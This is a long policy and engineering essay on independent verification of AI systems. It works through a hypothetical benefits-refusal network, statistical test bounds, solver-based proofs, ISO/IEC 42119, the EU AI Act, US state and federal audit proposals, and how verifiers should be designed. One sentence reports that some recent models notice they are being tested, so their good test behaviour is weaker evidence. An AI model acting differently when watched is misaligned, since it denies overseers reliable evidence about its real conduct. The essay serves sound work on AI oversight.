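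The caseworkers' decisions also count as correct under this target. If the caseworkers looked only at the last payslip, the network will learn to do the same, and the fault in the income rule will return even though nobody wrote it in. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) notes that "ground truth", the answer recorded for each item of data, does not always match the real-world value. The verifier should therefore have lawyers decide a sample of the past cases again before using the rest to judge the network.

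The best reply to this objection is that the agency can specify how the network must behave even if nobody can write down how it should reach its answers.

| Kind of requirement | Example for the benefits network | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | It recommends refusing fewer than 1% of the applicants who are entitled to benefits | Lawyers decide a random sample of cases |
| Groups | The same limit applies to seasonal workers on their own | Lawyers decide a separate sample for the group |
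| Conditions of use | It advises only on applications with twelve months of payroll records, and passes the rest to a caseworker | Submit incomplete and unusual applications |
| Forbidden outputs | It never recommends refusal for excess income if average earnings are below the legal limit | Search for counterexamples, or prove that none exist |

The figure of 1% is invented. Since IEEE 1012 has no pass mark, the agency or the legislature must choose the real limit.

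The last row also shows that part of the job can be done without machine learning. The supplier can calculate average earnings in ordinary code and block any refusal that contradicts the result, and the verifier can check that code in the usual way. The network can still be used for work that is hard to reduce to rules, such as finding the deductible fuel costs in a courier's receipts. The network would still need the same integrity level as the income calculation that uses its output.

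A system's behaviour is harder to specify when no statute sets out what it should do. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) present the views of a working group of engineers from universities, industry and government. They observe that we expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but that "reasonable" is very difficult to turn into requirements for a machine. One of their examples is a healthcare system that must decide how to explain a treatment to a patient and whether to encourage the patient to take part.

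### What an evaluator needs to see

Matthews and colleagues argue that checkers typically need the source code. In a neural network, most of that code only describes how to multiply and add. Each unit in the network computes something like

y = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The a's are the unit's inputs, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The same code could run a network that refuses every farm worker and another that refuses none. The difference is in the weights. There may be millions of them, and probably no single weight stands for "last month's earnings".

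The code around the network is still worth reading, because a module that assigns payslips to the wrong year would mislead even an excellent network. ISO/IEC assign unit tests to this kind of code, "beneath the level of the AI model". To examine the network itself, an evaluator needs:

- the training data and their origin, to see whose decisions the network imitates and which applicants the data leave out;
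- the weights, to run unlimited tests, confirm that the agency installed the version they examined, and attempt mathematical proofs;
- test cases the supplier has never had, because a network can score well on cases it has memorised;
- a record of every change to the data, the weights and the score above which the network recommends refusal.

The word "validation" can also mislead an evaluator. In machine learning, "validation data" are the data a developer uses to compare candidate models. A supplier who reports good validation results may therefore mean only that the chosen network performed better than the other candidates, which doesn't show that it suits the agency's use.

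The weights matter most for proofs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025), a draft, describes how to translate a trained network and a requirement into mathematical constraints. Let α describe the inputs of interest, φ the network's arithmetic, and β the output the requirement demands. A program called a solver then looks for a case that satisfies

α ∧ φ ∧ ¬β

The symbol ¬ means "not". For the benefits network, α could be "the applicant's average earnings are below the limit and the applicant meets every other condition", and β could be "the network recommends payment". Any case the solver finds is an applicant whom the network would wrongly refuse. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the requirement holds for every applicant described by α, including those nobody thought to test.

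Such proofs take a lot of computation because the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every network, and the time needed can grow very steeply with the network's size. Verifiers can use a faster method that approximates the network. If the method is sound, it never confirms a false property, but it may fail to confirm a true one, so a verifier might have to report "not proved" for a safe network. Proof also requires someone to write α and β precisely, which is feasible for average earnings but not for "reads receipts correctly".

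An evaluator without the weights can test the network as a black box by feeding it simulated applicants, which is enough to measure error rates. Suppliers have reasons to prefer black-box testing, since anyone who copies the weights has most of the product, and the training data may include applicants' private records. But the evaluator could examine the weights and data on the supplier's premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as courts have let experts read DNA software under protective orders.

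### What does a clean test show?

No one can test a network on every possible applicant, so the verifier has to infer its failure rate from a sample. Suppose the network fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

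(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

A verifier who sees no failures in n independent tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the network wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of entitled applicants, the verifier needs to test 300 entitled applicants and find no wrongful refusals. If each case takes an hour of a lawyer's time, 300 cases would take one lawyer about two months. To show a rate below one in a million, the verifier needs 3 million cases with no wrongful refusals, which would take one lawyer 1,500 years.

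Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups. The verifier therefore needs another 300 cases for seasonal workers alone. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to the lawyers who check the files, since they will find few wrongful refusals if they only skim.

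Good networks will also often fail this test. A network that wrongly refuses only 0.5% of entitled applicants, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. The verifier could allow one failure, but would have to decide this before starting and test about 470 cases. A verifier who restarted after each failure until 300 cases in a row succeeded could eventually approve almost any network.

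Conventional software has the same problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that measuring the reliability of this kind of software statistically would take an impractical amount of testing. Engineers can partly make up for this by examining the design and the code, which is much harder with a learned model. But testing takes far less work when a computer can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a budget of 100,000 evaluations to look for failures in language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had no failures on five of the test templates when its answer was the majority vote of eight attempts. If the evaluations were independent, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, and showing that would take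 300,000 tests without a failure.

The rule holds only if the test cases come from the same population as the real ones. Suppose the network wrongly refuses 20% of entitled seasonal workers and nobody else. In a city where they make up 1% of entitled applicants, the overall rate of wrongful refusal is 0.2%, and the network has a 55% chance of passing 300 tests. If it passes, the verifier correctly concludes that the city's rate is below 1%. In a farming county where seasonal workers make up 30% of entitled applicants, the same network's overall rate is 6%.

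Testing can miss rare failures even if the test population matches the population in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model may receive orders of magnitude more queries in use than in testing. A model could pass all 300,000 tests and still have a failure rate of one in 100,000, which would produce 10,000 failures in a billion queries.

Some recent models also say during a test that they are being tested, so their good behaviour there is weaker evidence about real use.

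**When to stop testing.** Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a partial answer to the problem of coverage. They reason that a developer can fix or plan for a kind of failure that testing has revealed, so they estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind. Their method resembles a gambler betting that this chance has fallen below a threshold u. After each case, the gambler's money is multiplied by

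1 + λ(u − X)

Here λ is the size of the bet, and X is 1 if the case reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of a new kind of failure is u or higher, the gambler does not gain on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. Reaching that amount is therefore strong evidence that the chance is now below u. Li and colleagues combine many such bets, and testers may check the result after every case and stop at any time.

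They tried the method on records of AI coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When a cheaper AI judge did much of the labelling, it needed only 896 trusted labels, but 8,943 sessions. A limit of 10% seems far too loose for a high-risk system, although a benefits network probably has fewer ways to fail than a coding agent.

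The method can also correct for a test population that differs from the real one, if the tester knows how they differ. In the example above, each seasonal worker in the city sample would count about thirty times as much when the verifier estimated the county's rate. But a sample of 300 would contain only about three seasonal workers, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on them.

Sometimes the developer hopes to see no successes instead of no failures, for example when testing whether an AI agent could acquire resources on its own. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how much such a result shows about real use. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the result supports a chance below 1% that the agent will complete the task within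 169 attempts in real use. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the result supports that bound for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, and the test does not check that assumption.

Engineers can also avoid testing directly for very rare events. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Testing this directly would require keeping unverified vehicles on the road for a very long time. For conventional systems, engineers instead set a reliability requirement for each sensor, actuator and controller so that the whole system meets the target. Leahy and colleagues think this approach must develop further to cover how autonomous systems interpret what they sense and plan their actions.

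### When the model changes

When software changes, IEEE 1012 requires verifiers to repeat the tasks that the change affects. In an ordinary program they can often trace those effects. For example, changing the wording on the statistics page doesn't affect the income calculation. But retraining can alter every weight in a network at once, so verifiers can't assume that any earlier result still holds for the retrained network.

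The second check can take much less work than the first. The requirements and most of the hazard analysis still apply, and a computer can rerun the tests overnight. The verifier can also save most of the lawyers' time by comparing the two versions. Suppose they give the same advice on 9,850 of 10,000 past applications. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their number of errors must come from the other 150 cases. If lawyers decide those cases and side with the new version in 100, the new version makes 50 fewer errors than the old one. This takes 150 hours instead of 10,000. The comparison does not reveal errors that both versions make. The verifier must also regularly replace some of the cases, or the supplier may tune the network to them.

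A network that keeps learning from each application has no fixed version to check. Leahy and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system could assess whether changes have weakened its own verification, warn its users, and perhaps rerun its own tests. They add that the part of the system that does this would also have to be verified. For a benefits agency, it seems simpler to forbid the network from learning while in use and have the supplier submit each new version for verification. The network will then adapt more slowly, so the agency will depend more on recurring audits to detect drift between versions. If the supplier has built its product on another company's model, it also needs a contract that prevents that company from replacing the model without notice.

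### One model, many uses

A general-purpose language model has no single intended use to validate it against. IEEE-USA raised the problem of such multi-task systems with NIST in 2022. The usual approach is to validate each application separately, which fits IEEE 1012 because the integrity level already depends on use.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a similar proposal for language models. A tool that helps decide who gets credit should not have the same tolerance for failure as one that searches a company's files, even though both may run on the same model. Each use gets a "failure budget", a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

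Separate budgets are sensible, but the weights are questionable. Six trivial failures count as much against the budget as one critical failure, so a benefits assistant could offset a wrongful refusal that leaves a family homeless by writing six fewer clumsy sentences. An agency would do better to set a separate limit for critical failures.

Validating each application also leaves gaps. A firm that rents a model may have no access to its weights or training data, so its verifier can only test the model's outputs. Caseworkers might use the assistant in ways nobody has validated, such as asking whether an applicant seems to be lying, unless the supplier blocks such questions. A fault in the underlying model can affect hundreds of applications, while each verifier sees only one. The model's developer could reduce repeated testing by having an independent party check the properties that matter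 in every application, such as forbidden outputs, and giving the evidence to every customer's verifier. Each verifier would still need to test the finished application with the people who will use it.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

IEEE 1012 specifies what checkers must do but, as Costello noted, not how to do it. For AI, the ISO/IEC 42119 series fills part of that gap. Part 2, published in November 2025, adapts an older series on software testing to AI. Testers are meant to choose their tests according to the risks they have identified, much as IEEE 1012 scales the work to the integrity level.

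Part 2 adds two stages between the unit tests and the integration tests. In data quality testing, testers examine the data behind the model. For the benefits network, they could check whether the data include enough seasonal workers and whether the recorded decisions followed the statute. In model testing, they examine the trained model on its own for problems such as wrong answers and bias, to check that it "performs acceptably" in its intended context. This again leaves somebody else to decide what is acceptable. ISO/IEC consider it "essential" to repeat the initial tests periodically once the system is in use.

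Part 3 covers formal methods (such as the solver), simulation, and evaluation, which includes statistical measures and tests with users. ISO and IEC call these three "verification and validation analysis" and treat them as a complement to testing. The draft begins with the cautious statement that "some AI systems can be verified" against their specifications, and it recommends no single approach for all AI systems.

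ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* has also been slow to appear. Voting on the draft ended in September 2025, and ISO referred it back to the committee the following month. It returned to the approval stage in February 2026 as a second final draft, which is still the latest version in the catalogue of ANSI, the American standards body.

The parts most relevant to general-purpose models are at an earlier stage. Part 7 will cover red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and a working group has drafted Part 8, on assessing systems that generate text from prompts. BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), a related draft from February, covers statistical methods. For now, an agency could use IEEE 1012 to decide who checks the network and how thoroughly, and Part 2 to plan the tests.

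### What has changed since 2024?

Leahy and colleagues cited IEEE 1012 as guidance on the verification process and focused on the technical problems that autonomous systems add. In 2024 they considered verifying decisions that depend on opaque AI an unsolved problem, partly because any assumptions about the data "will very likely be wrong". They also wanted better ways to describe the conditions in which a system should work and to detect when it is operating outside them.

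The clearest progress since then has been with small networks that have few inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method for meeting aviation certification objectives by dividing each input into steps and checking the network's answer for every allowed combination. A "safety net" corrects each wrong answer, so no errors remain on the combinations checked.

Five inputs of 100 steps each give 10 billion combinations, which a computer checking a million a second finishes in under three hours. But if the benefits network received twelve monthly earnings figures in 100 steps each, there would be 10²⁴ combinations, and the same computer would need about 32 billion years. The method also requires a known right answer for every combination, so it is well suited to a network that stands in for an existing formula or table, but of little use for one that reads receipts.

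AI may also help with the requirements themselves. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes using large AI models to turn plain-English requirements into precise, testable ones, and gives the example of an experimental NASA rover that must keep moving until it reaches a traffic cone. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) describes how to break a broad requirement into measurable ones, link each to its tests, and combine the results into a verdict. This method is close to the traceability analysis in IEEE 1012, and would let an auditor trace the 1% limit on wrongful refusals to the cases that tested it.

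The difficulty remains despite these tools. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still described a "persistent specification bottleneck", because safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports and people's unstated expectations. It proposes that AI suggest candidate requirements and that people review them alongside formal checks and test evidence. The review is essential because a model drafting the benefits requirements could take "income" to mean last month's earnings just as easily as the original developer did.

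## Which laws and proposals require something like it?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have adopted parts of IEEE-USA's recommendation, but none of the main rules combines an independent check before deployment with recurring outside audits and public reports. The EU's AI Act covers systems like the benefits program but lets suppliers check their own. Illinois requires yearly outside audits, but only of the largest AI developers.

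| Rule | Check before deployment | Independent checker | Recurring audit | Public reports | Named standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-USA's recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Government systems only | IEEE 1012 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | For some systems | Mostly the provider's own monitoring | Entry in a database | European standards, unfinished |
| California SB 53 | Developer's own report | No | No | Safety framework and developer's report | None |
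| New York RAISE Act | Developer's own report | No | No | Safety framework and developer's report | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's own report | For the yearly audit | Yes, from 2028 | Also a redacted audit report | None |
| US agencies' own AI | Agency's own tests | Not required | Agency's own monitoring | List of uses | None |
| White House accord | Open | Outside auditors | Open | Open | Open |

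### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a high-risk system mainly by its field of use, whereas IEEE-USA defines it by consequence and likelihood. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is entitled to public benefits, so the benefits program would normally be high-risk in the EU even if the agency had placed it at level 1.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this may be internal or involve a third party, depending on the system. For benefits systems, the Act prescribes the internal procedure. The provider confirms that its quality management complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. A provider who believes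 that "income" means last month's earnings could do all of this honestly and still sell the faulty program. Outside examiners, called notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

After the sale, the provider must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Public authorities can demand the documentation, but the public sees only an entry in an EU database.

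These duties have not started yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the harmonised European standards. A provider that follows one of these standards may presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Buscemi and colleagues found that the committee responsible, JTC 21, was still writing them. Governments were also still designating notified bodies. In the meantime, providers have to decide for themselves what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

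Buscemi and colleagues propose ways to check each requirement. They distinguish controls, which concern procedures and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of their methods for human oversight are controls. An assessor would confirm, for example, that a caseworker can override the program, but would not measure how often caseworkers catch its mistakes. The audit that inserts fictional applications with wrong advice would measure this directly.

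### IEEE 1012 in European standard-setting

IEEE 1012 has little visible role in Europe's work on AI standards. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined eight IEEE documents that might support the proposed Act. Two experts read each document separately and then agreed on a score from 0 to 1 for how well it covered each legal requirement. The study does not mention IEEE 1012.

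The researchers recommended three of the documents, on algorithmic bias, transparency and ethical design. The transparency standard scored 0.75 on record-keeping, the highest score in the study. A draft IEEE standard on evaluating deep learning, which is closer in subject to IEEE 1012, scored 0.50 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The reviewers found it sound on organisation but lacking detail on technical methods.

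The researchers chose most of the documents from IEEE's collections on ethics and AI and did not consider what assessors would need for conformity assessment, so leaving out IEEE 1012 was not a judgement on its quality. But European standards bodies have agreements for adopting work from ISO and IEC, and Soler Garrido and colleagues expected most of the international material to come from those two organisations. They also knew of a planned ISO/IEC specification on verification and validation analysis for AI, a subject now covered by Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series. European standards therefore seem more likely to draw on that series than on IEEE 1012. A supplier could still use IEEE 1012 to produce evidence for its assessment, but would gain no legal presumption by using it.

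One of the study's criticisms is that IEEE's certification criteria for transparency used words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which left the scoring largely to individual assessors. The same criticism would apply to IEEE 1012, because a team rating the benefits program has to judge what counts as "major" or "extensive" social loss.

### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and mainly address catastrophic risks. None of them would apply to the benefits supplier unless it trained such a model itself. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three as very similar apart from the Illinois audits. Each requires covered developers to publish and follow a framework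 for managing catastrophic risks.

In Illinois, a developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the report summarises the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so in the report.

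Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois requires them under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses that threshold later has 90 days before the duty begins. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary notes that some industry groups still oppose the audits.

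The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This goes further than IEEE-USA, which doesn't recommend that private companies publish anything. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and up to $3 million for each later one.

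The Illinois audit resembles verification more than validation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor examines compliance with the law's framework requirements. The law says which subjects the framework must cover, but the company writes it and decides much of what counts as acceptable risk. An auditor could correctly find that a company followed its framework even if the framework was weak, just as a checker could confirm that the benefits program followed its income rule even if the rule was wrong.

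Between audits, the state relies on developers' own reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a requirement that developers assess the catastrophic risks from using frontier models inside the company and send summaries of these assessments to the emergency management agency, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

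### Federal agencies and the White House accord

Federal rules on agencies' own AI are the closest American counterpart to what IEEE-USA recommends for government. A Biden-era memorandum called for agencies to test how AI performed in real use at least once a year and after significant modifications. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it, and in April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which still calls for testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards for "high-impact" AI. A federal system for deciding on benefits would probably qualify. Agencies can do the testing and monitoring themselves, and they publish inventories of their AI uses instead of full verification reports. The memorandum does not bind state or county agencies.

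In May 2026, the Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before their release. Government testers don't need a company's fee, but under a voluntary agreement they do need its cooperation.

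On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they have the standards the auditors will presumably use.

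*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Factory auditors in Gujarat reported false readings under the same arrangement. Still, hiring an auditor goes further than internal testing, and the January standards could improve the arrangement if they also cover the auditors' independence.

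### What is an independent verification organization?

An independent verification organization is a licensed private body that assesses AI systems against set criteria. A company that wanted or needed an assessment would hire such an organization or be assigned one from a central pool. A public authority could withdraw the licence of an organization that did poor work.

Several states have started to create such bodies, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require AI companies to use them. A companion law will require AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut will approve up to five organisations in a pilot, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia is studying the idea, and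 an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

The most detailed federal plan is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would require licensed organisations to audit large developers of frontier models twice a year. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would issue most of the licences. Airia, which sells AI governance software, says instead that states would license the auditors and CAISI would oversee them on a budget of $100 million a year.

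According to Airia, the auditors would check whether developers had met their duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The draft doesn't define what evidence would show compliance. One auditor might accept a list of the sources of a model's training data, while another might ask for records showing how the developer had vetted each source. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite but defensible conclusions about the same company.

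The draft would also suspend some state duties on developers for three years. If the draft became law in 2027, the suspension could still be in force when the first Illinois audits were due. The draft leaves unclear whether developers would then face one set of audits or two, a question Airia raises.

### Where the bills stand

None of the federal proposals has become law. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would have verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department assess very large developers every six months. Transformer (2026), an AI policy publication, compares three later proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, as they stood on 4 December:

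- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

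Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The wrong income rule in the earlier example, which does $1.5 million in damage a year, would take more than 660 years to reach $1 billion. The other federal proposals also focus on frontier models, so a benefits agency would gain little from any of them.

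### How Kalkar and colleagues would design the verifiers

Kalkar and colleagues object to this focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks. They want independent verification organizations to examine ordinary systems in use as well, and their recommendations are in some ways closer to IEEE 1012 than any of the bills are. Their own organizations work on AI evaluation, so they have a stake in the subject.

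Lawmakers would decide which systems need independent verification, using criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and whether people can contest a decision. Verifiers would apply those criteria but not choose which risks deserve regulation. The requirement would depend on how a system is used, so a model might need verification to screen job applicants but not to draft emails.

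Each finding would cover a particular version, purpose, group of users and setting. A favourable finding in a city would not apply to a farming county, for the same reason that a local validation doesn't. Verifiers could also report that they had too little evidence to decide, so a company could not pass by withholding data. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside software company for data about its system. The agency did not provide credible, complete and timely data when the state's auditor general asked for it, which impeded later audits.

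**Conflicts of interest.** Companies would pay fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would select and pay the verifiers. A company could object to a verifier who had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement. Evaluators who held equity in the company, or whose immediate family did, would have to withdraw. Verifiers could not sell advice on fixing the problems they found, and their pay would not depend on the result or rise with the number of failures.

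The plan includes much of what worked in Gujarat. Part of the fund would pay other verifiers to repeat some assessments, as engineers there repeated some of the measurements. But the administrator could assign work by competitive selection, whereas the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors at random. Competition may produce better-qualified verifiers, but it also gives them a reason to please whoever selects them.

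Verification would continue after deployment, using incident reports and data from real use, and a new version would need a new review. Continued checking matters because leading AI companies release a model about every two months. An auditor who came twice a year would find about three new models each time, and the yearly auditor in Illinois would find about six. An oversight body would review a sample of the verifiers' work, including some engagements chosen at random, and could suspend or remove verifiers that performed badly.

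This plan needs a body to designate verifiers, a fund administrator, certifiers for individual evaluators, institutions to test the evaluation methods, and an authority to settle disputes. Most of these do not exist, so Kalkar and colleagues would introduce the requirements in stages. That seems sensible, although a company under the White House accord must find an auditor by the end of December.

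### Flexible management or outside checks?

Some critics would rather require companies to manage their own risks. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. For instance, banning the use of race in a model might achieve little if the model could infer race from postcodes. They prefer management-based regulation, in which each company must identify its risks, write procedures for reducing them, monitor the results and update the plan. Similar laws have reduced toxic pollution and foodborne illness.

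This is a good argument against prescribing one design or one test for all AI. It is weaker against IEEE 1012, which sets tasks but leaves the methods and pass marks to the project. Coglianese and Crum also accept that performance tests can be reasonable for tools with narrow, well-defined tasks, and the benefits program is such a tool.

Coglianese and Crum also concede that companies may only "go through the motions", and that "auditing of some sort" will be necessary. One of their examples supports outside review. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but could not determine what she was. They suggest that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have recommended more testing at night. The remaining disagreement is over how much an outsider should do. A reviewer of management plans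 might read the benefits supplier's procedure for checking requirements and approve it, while an independent verifier would compare the income rule with the statute.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar objection to approval before release. To certify a general-purpose system once and for all, a regulator would have to foresee every tool the system might use, including tools not yet invented, and every setting it might operate in. The commentary proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead. IEEE-USA would reply that it asks for both. A benefits agency knows before launch the setting in which its system will operate, and applicants should not have to suffer wrongful refusals for an evaluator to discover them.

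### Should the law regulate uses, models or companies?

John deVadoss criticizes rules aimed at AI models and would regulate uses of AI instead. IEEE 1012 fits this position fairly well because the integrity level depends on how people use a system. A rule based on use would cover the benefits program whether it contained a written income rule, a small neural network or a rented language model.

Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* raises the counterargument that rules based on use often reach much further than they seem. If 1,000 small firms used the same model to sort job applications, a rule on hiring could require 1,000 checks, while a rule on the model might require one. But one check of the model could not show how each firm used it.

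A third option is to regulate the companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommends that a law on frontier AI cover large developers as entities, much as financial regulation covers firms whose products change quickly. Illinois does roughly this with its revenue threshold. An entity rule can cover risks that arise before there is a product to assess, such as the theft of an unreleased model. It would miss a five-person company whose program refuses thousands of farm workers. The Carnegie proposal does not cover narrow systems like this one or exclude other kinds of rules, so it is compatible with separate checks on high-risk uses.

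### Industry's case for internal assessment

BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* gives the software industry's case for internal impact assessments over mandatory outside audits. A company's own staff know the product, can start sooner and do not have to send trade secrets or customers' data to anyone else. Small firms could use existing employees instead of hiring auditors. Regulators could still ask for the assessments during an investigation.

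BSA's strongest point in October 2024 was that auditors lacked agreed standards to audit against. It mentioned a draft standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, which ISO and IEC have since published as ISO/IEC 42006. Kalkar and colleagues suggest using this standard when designating verifiers. Its publication weakens BSA's objection, but a standard for auditing management systems does not specify how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

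Confidentiality is a better reason to control outsiders' access than to exclude them, as the protective orders for DNA software showed. A regulator who reads assessments only during an investigation needs a reason to open one, and the refused farm workers may never complain. If a supplier misunderstood the law, its internal assessment would probably repeat the mistake.

Both BSA and Kalkar and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of US public companies, as an example of the oversight that auditors need. BSA concludes that audits should not be compulsory until agreed standards exist, while Kalkar and colleagues would build the institutions now and add duties as methods improve.

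### Lenient verifiers and absent regulators

Licensing alone does not make a verifier strict. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's AI evaluators with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for ratings of their own securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

This kind of shopping can defeat verification even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each verifier has a probability r of missing a serious fault, independently of the others, and a company may try k verifiers and publish only the best report. The chance that it obtains a favourable report on a faulty system is

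1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If each verifier has a 20% chance of giving a favourable report, a company that tries five has a 67% chance of getting at least one. The increase is smaller if verifiers tend to miss the same faults. Assigning the verifier centrally removes the effect, and requiring companies to disclose every audit they commission would reduce it.

Legal protection could also make verifiers careless. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would give them immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Airia expects this to encourage firms to enter the market, which may be necessary while there are so few. But someone harmed by a negligent audit could not sue the auditor, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent to negligence.

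The other worry is that private verifiers will displace public regulators. Connecticut's pilot moves slightly in this direction, because a company can use a favourable assessment to defend itself in court against someone its system harmed. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the verifiers to producing evidence and leave regulators and courts to decide what follows from it. The SAFE AI Act would go further and have government evaluators do some of the work. This would avoid dependence on a company's fees, but the government would have to recruit the same scarce experts.

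Whichever model a legislature chooses, it needs officials who can read an audit report critically. New York City's reviewers missed most of the potential violations of the city's hiring law that state auditors found at the same companies.
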